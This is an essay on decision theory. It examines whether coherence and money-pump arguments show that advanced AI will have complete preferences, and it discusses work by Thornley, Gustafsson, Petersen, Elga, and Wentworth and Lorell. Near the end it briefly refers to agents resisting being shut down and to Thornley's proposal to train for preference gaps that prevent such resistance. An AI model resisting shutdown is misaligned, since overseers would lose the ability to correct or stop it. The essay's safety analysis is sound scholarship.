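An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the money pump. By offer 4 it has turned down the album and $1, so it won't take the album alone, and it keeps the egg and $2. At offer 2 it has turned down the egg and $1, so it won't take the egg alone. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the egg and $2 or to the album and $1. Compared with what it would have after paying, the agent prefers the egg and $2 and doesn't disprefer the album and $1, so precaution is now a reason not to pay.

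### What rationality requires and what AI will do

Whether the policy is a good reply to Gustafsson depends on whether past options can matter. His book argues at length against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan one would not otherwise follow. Some versions have the agent act against its preferences, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. For example, the job candidate could plan to refuse everything the dean offers, but would then have to turn down the assistant post at the last offer despite preferring it to the full professorship.

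The version closest to Thornley's policy is a milder one that Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which the agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that this approach would block his forcing pump if it were rationally required, but he denies that it is. For example, an agent at offer 4 might have planned to keep the egg and $2. When it made the plan, its reason for not aiming at the album alone was that it could have had the album and a dollar. That option is no longer available at offer 4, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the album alone.

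He may be right about offer 4 considered by itself, but the pump also requires an agent that can't count on itself to refuse the album alone, and an agent that reliably follows a policy can. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain which way they will break ties, and replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that moving on at node 1 is irrational even for an agent that is certain it will take the album and so sees no risk of losing the dollar.

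Thornley does not have to settle this dispute, because Gustafsson concludes that rational agents must have complete preferences, whereas the coherence argument is that advanced AI will actually have them. To support that claim, Decision-Tree Separability has to be a prediction that what an advanced agent is disposed to choose at a node will not depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. The prediction is false if even one advanced agent follows the policy. An agent with preferential gaps has good reason to follow it, since the policy prevents losses and never requires the agent to act against its own preferences. Even by Gustafsson's standards, an agent that always takes the album at node 2 does nothing irrational there.

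Someone who predicts that advanced AI will have complete preferences because it will avoid dominated strategies has to explain why it wouldn't avoid them by adopting this policy. None of this shows that advanced AI will have preferential gaps, or that it will adopt the policy if it does.

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also depend on Completeness. His pump for Transitivity assumes it, and his pump for Independence assumes both Completeness and Transitivity. His case for Continuity, which he describes as almost a money-pump argument, assumes the other three axioms. The dean's scheme still works against a cycle of strict preferences without Completeness, but Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates Transitivity without having a cycle. Thornley concludes that if Completeness fails,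 Gustafsson's pumps don't establish the other three axioms either, and he suspects that earlier, less careful pumps don't establish them. This is slightly awkward for him, because his own proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

### Choosing whole plans

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule in his post *Why Subagents?*, that an agent should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. An agent following this rule that starts with the egg and the dollar would never swap them for the album, so Chang's pump can't start.

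Thornley points out that the rule fails when the later offer is better. Suppose the agent starts with only the egg. It can trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's rule, the agent refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It keeps only the egg, though two trades would have given it the egg and a dollar.

Thornley's policy, as he words it, doesn't prevent this mistake either. The policy applies only to options the agent has already turned down, and an agent that keeps the egg at the start hasn't turned anything down yet. To avoid the mistake, the agent has to look ahead and see that one of the available plans is better than keeping the egg.

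Longer series of choices also call for planning. An agent might turn down the egg plus a dollar, then the album plus a dollar, and finally have to choose between the egg alone and the album alone. The policy forbids both, so the agent needs to foresee this and take the album plus the dollar when offered.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proposes a rule that covers these cases. He set out to refute Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that preferential gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain when its preferences leave the choice open.

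His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. The agent first eliminates any plan it considers strictly worse than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. From the rest, it picks any plan that was not strictly worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. An agent that starts with the egg alone eliminates the plan of keeping it, because another plan leads to the egg and a dollar. The rule breaks some ties but never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

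Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable under assumptions that are in one respect weaker than Thornley's. Strict preferences need not be transitive, only Suzumura consistent, which means that no chain of "at least as preferred" comparisons leads back to its starting point if any link is a strict preference. The proof also assumes that the decision trees are finite and that the agent has precise credences, so gaps in its preferences don't come from vagueness in its beliefs.

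When the agent knows what every choice leads to, the rule works both for an agent that picks an acceptable plan afresh at each node and for one that predicts its later choices by backward induction. Under uncertainty, the proof for the agent that plans afresh, but not the proof for backward induction, also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

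Petersen also shows that an agent using backward induction can end up with a dominated outcome if it ignores which plans were worse at earlier stages, even if it splits the problem at each tie and works out what would follow from each way of breaking it. Taking past options into account conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that they should make no difference to whether a choice is rational. The theorems don't refute that principle, but they show that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies if it doesn't follow it. Petersen also argues against the suspicion of some of Thornley's critics that the rule would gradually make such an agent behave as if its preferences were complete.

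## Objections to Thornley's answer

### Yudkowsky's swaps and the complete class theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose essays Thornley criticizes, replied in the comments that he could supply the missing theorem. When an agent can't compare two goods, he wrote, he would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object because it has no preference either way. He would deal with Transitivity by trading the agent around a cycle, and then apply the complete class theorem.

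That theorem is about policies, which specify what an agent does in response to each possible observation. It implies that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities that are above zero for every possible state of the world. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether it will rain. One can then plot each policy as a point on a graph, using its utility if it rains and its utility if it doesn't. If no available policy, or random mixture of policies, improves on a given point, one can draw a straight line through that point with every other point on or below the line. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two states, which serve as their probabilities. For example, if three policies have utilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), the last one maximizes expected utility for any probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6.

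Thornley replied that this proof assumes Completeness from the start. An agent with a preferential gap has no single utility function, so there are no numbers to plot and no line from which to read off probabilities. The swaps don't establish Completeness either, because an agent with no preference between two goods is free to refuse a swap, and an agent that follows Thornley's policy will refuse any swap that would complete a money pump.

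Yudkowsky objected that a rock would escape the theorem in the same way, since it has no preferences. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. This is correct, but Yudkowsky mainly wanted an example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated behavior without behaving like an expected utility maximizer. He added that agents are dominated when they "forego free money", not only when someone pumps money out of them.

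An agent with gaps in its preferences will still accept some offers. Another commenter pointed out that someone who can't rank an apple against a banana will still swap one for the other if the swap comes with $10,000. But an agent with gaps can miss a sure gain when the offers come one at a time.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) describes such a case in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. An agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It gets two offers in quick succession, both bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. It knows about both offers from the start and learns nothing about H between them.

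| | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

An agent with a single credence never refuses both bets. Bet A has a positive expected value if the credence in rain is below 0.6, and bet B has one if the credence is above 0.4, so at least one of them always has a positive expected value. But suppose the agent's credence is spread over the range from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If the agent prefers one option to another only when it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, the agent has a preferential gap between each bet and no bet. It may refuse A, then refuse B, and miss a sure $5.

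Elga calls this a variant of the diachronic Dutch book argument, which uses bets made at different times. It is the closest thing to a Dutch book against preferential gaps, except that the agent misses a gain instead of taking a loss. Refusing both bets is also a dominated strategy by Thornley's definition, since taking both is better whatever the weather. Bradley's point that an agent will accept a package with a guaranteed profit doesn't apply here, because the bets aren't offered as a package.

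Isaac Levi, who defended indeterminate probabilities, accepted that an agent may rationally refuse both bets. Elga finds this absurd but admits he has no further argument against it. Their disagreement doesn't affect predictions about how advanced AI will behave, because a very capable system would presumably want the $5 whoever is right.

Elga considers several rules that would let the agent keep its spread-out credence without refusing both bets. One is to bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45. But the agent would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin for a precise credence should be just as suspicious of a precise price. Under another rule, refusing bet A narrows the agent's credence to the range from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes bet B attractive. But that rule would also require someone who put on a rain poncho to become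 more confident of rain without having learned anything about the weather.

The agent could also refuse bet A with a plan to accept bet B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has a widely spread credence in rain. In one situation, she refuses bet A and is then offered bet B. In another, she is offered only bet B. Accepting bet B has the same consequences in both situations, in every respect Sally cares about, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept it in one and leave her free to refuse it in the other. Sally would have a reason to keep her plan if she disliked breaking plans, but she cares only about money. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

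Thornley's policy is a plan of this kind, but as he words it, it allows the agent to refuse both bets. The agent doesn't strictly prefer bet A to having nothing, so after it turns down A, the policy permits it to turn down bet B too.

The policy works if a turned-down plan counts as a turned-down option. By refusing bet A, the agent also gave up the plan of taking both bets, which was worth $5 for certain. It strictly prefers $5 to getting nothing, so the policy forbids it to refuse bet B. The policy allows it to accept because it doesn't strictly prefer $5 to bet B, which is worth $10 at a probability of 0.8. Accepting doesn't go against its preferences either, since it has a preferential gap between bet B and getting nothing.

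Petersen's rule compares whole plans from the start. It also rules out refusing both bets, because that is strictly worse than accepting both. His proof assumes precise credences, so it doesn't cover Elga's agent in general, but the calculation above is enough for these two bets.

Sally's case is still an objection to anyone who says that rationality requires the policy. Thornley and Gustafsson have the same disagreement about whether past options can matter, and the same answer can be given here. Elga's argument gives no reason to predict that advanced AI will ignore the offers it has refused, and it doesn't show that Sally would be making a mistake by accepting bet B.

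Elga later withdrew part of his argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he grants that an agent can collect the $5 without a plan if it always picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. If such an agent takes bet A, it will also take bet B, because a certain $5 beats holding bet A alone, which has a minimum expected value of −$5. If it refuses bet A, it will refuse bet B too, because bet B alone has a minimum of −$7.50. The agent looks ahead, sees that it is choosing between $5 and nothing, and takes both bets.

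The cautious agent with the rain tickets follows this rule and has no preferential gaps, so its success is no defense of such gaps. Elga notes that the rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

Even if Elga were right about everything else, his argument would establish only that credences should be precise. An agent with precise credences can still have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

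### How the agent looks from outside

Thornley's agent remembers which options it has turned down. Charlie Steiner argued in the comments that this memory makes the agent's preferences look complete from the outside, especially after it has run for a long time. Lucius Bushnaq agreed and added that decision theory treats agents as black boxes. On his view, an agent has complete preferences if its behavior can be consistently described as maximizing a utility function, however it makes its decisions.

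Thornley replied that one can't tell whether behavior is dominated without saying what the agent's preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it has preferences about flavors, it is wasting money, and one can predict that it will stop. If it has preferences about whole sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. A coherence argument is supposed to predict that agents will change their behavior to avoid dominated strategies, so it must first specify what their preferences are about.

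Once the objects are things like eggs and albums, an observer can detect a gap in an agent's preferences from its choices. In Thornley's example, an agent trades the egg for the album, trades the album back for the egg, and then declines to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would mean it was indifferent, so it would take the album plus a dollar. Thornley's policy permits all three choices. An agent with a gap can also refuse to pay even a tiny amount to swap some chance of the egg for an equal chance of the album, whether or not the album comes with a dollar.

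Steiner's point about time is stronger. Another commenter asked whether the agent satisfies Completeness whenever it faces a decision for the second time. Thornley said it doesn't, because an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must act as if it prefers the egg to a slightly worse album, but can still lack a preference between the egg and the original album. But he conceded that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

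For example, suppose the agent once kept the egg and turned down the album plus $100. Read literally, the policy forbids it from ever choosing the album alone after that, so it will always pick the egg over the album. This reading is too strict, since it would also forbid someone who once turned down a free lunch from ever accepting a worse one. If the policy covers only a single series of offers, the agent still has gaps in its preferences at the start of each new series, and someone has to decide where one series ends and the next begins.

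One commenter thought that the agent in Thornley's example differed only slightly from an expected utility maximizer. That may be true of an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences. But Thornley pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave quite differently from an expected utility maximizer.

### Trades the agent does not foresee

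Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. A commenter suggested that an agent without this knowledge would do better to be indifferent than to have a gap in its preferences. Thornley replied that surprises can also hurt an agent with complete preferences, like the one that turned down $10 and ended up with $9.

Complete preferences can still help, as in a case the commenter gave in reply. An agent first chooses between the egg and the album. Whichever it takes, it then gets an unexpected choice: keep that item and get a dollar, or swap it for the other item.

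An indifferent agent takes the dollar in either case, without needing foresight. An agent with a preferential gap may take the egg and then swap it for the album, although it could have had the album and a dollar. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent never had a chance to turn down the album with the dollar. The agent could take the dollar whenever it has a gap, but then it would act more like an indifferent agent.

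An agent that violates Transitivity can also lose money when it doesn't expect later offers. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might choose C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. An agent that expects the later offers avoids this loss by choosing A at the start.

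Thornley accepted that the pump seems to work against an agent without foresight. Since he had begun to doubt that advanced AI will know its future trades, he agreed there may be reason to expect it to have transitive preferences. He added that other considerations count against this, and mentioned a paper in progress about them by the philosopher Adam Bales. Transitivity would support one of the assumptions in Thornley's own proof, and it doesn't imply Completeness.

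The same agent can behave strangely even with foresight. If A costs a penny at the start, the agent will still choose A, because it knows that choosing C would end up costing two. But if A and C are both free and no trades follow, it will sometimes choose C. It therefore seems to pay a penny to avoid extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational but noted that the strategy isn't dominated, since the agent never ends up with one option when it strictly prefers another available one. The commenter who devised the case thought the strategy was close enough to dominated to justify keeping Transitivity.

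### Committing to fill the gaps

The remaining objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to fill them. John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that they do, because an agent can do better by committing in advance to a more complete set of preferences.

Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. They value three of the toppings as follows:

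| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

In a simple version of the case, the pair has a 50% chance of holding a mushroom pizza and being offered anchovy, and a 50% chance of holding anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

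The deal doesn't always benefit both of them. If the offer of pepperoni is three times as likely as the offer of anchovy, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability one-third, anchovy remains as likely as before, and the only change is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. This raises David's average from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like this one are unstable, and that the only stable preferences are those of a utility maximizer. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and note that it may fail if John and David disagree about which offers are likely.

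The loss is real, but it occurs because the traders judge each trade separately. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their traders are "inconsistently myopic", since they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. If the traders planned ahead, they would rule out refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for each of them.

David and John can plan without filling the gap in their preferences. If the offers are equally likely, accepting only the anchovy gives David 3 and John 1, and accepting only the pepperoni gives David an average of 1.5 and John 2.5. Neither plan is worse for both people than accepting both trades, so three of the four plans remain open. As with Elga's bets, they only have to avoid the plan of refusing both trades. Thornley's policy doesn't rule that plan out, because they haven't turned anything down when the offer arrives.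 They need a rule that compares whole plans, like Petersen's.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for an agent that can't plan but whose preferences come from a process that can favor better long-run results. They suggest that a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network might be such a process. Training that rewards good results could then push a short-sighted system toward complete preferences. However, this would depend on how people train the system, and a designer who wanted incomplete preferences could train for them instead. Thornley later proposed this in *The shutdown problem* (2024), so that agents would be useful but not resist being shut down.

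### Detecting gaps in language models

One commenter on Thornley's post expected an advanced AI to think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it valued more. The commenter found it unnatural that an AI would pick each half the time, still do so after one of them improved slightly, and yet always take the improved version over the original. To find gaps in a language model's preferences, a tester would have to look for this pattern by applying Thornley's sweetening test and asking each question many times. Comparing only two outcomes can't reveal a gap, because an even split could also mean that the model is indifferent, or that it picks whichever option comes first and the tester has varied the order. Fitting one utility function to the answers would hide a gap, since the function would give the two outcomes nearly equal utilities.
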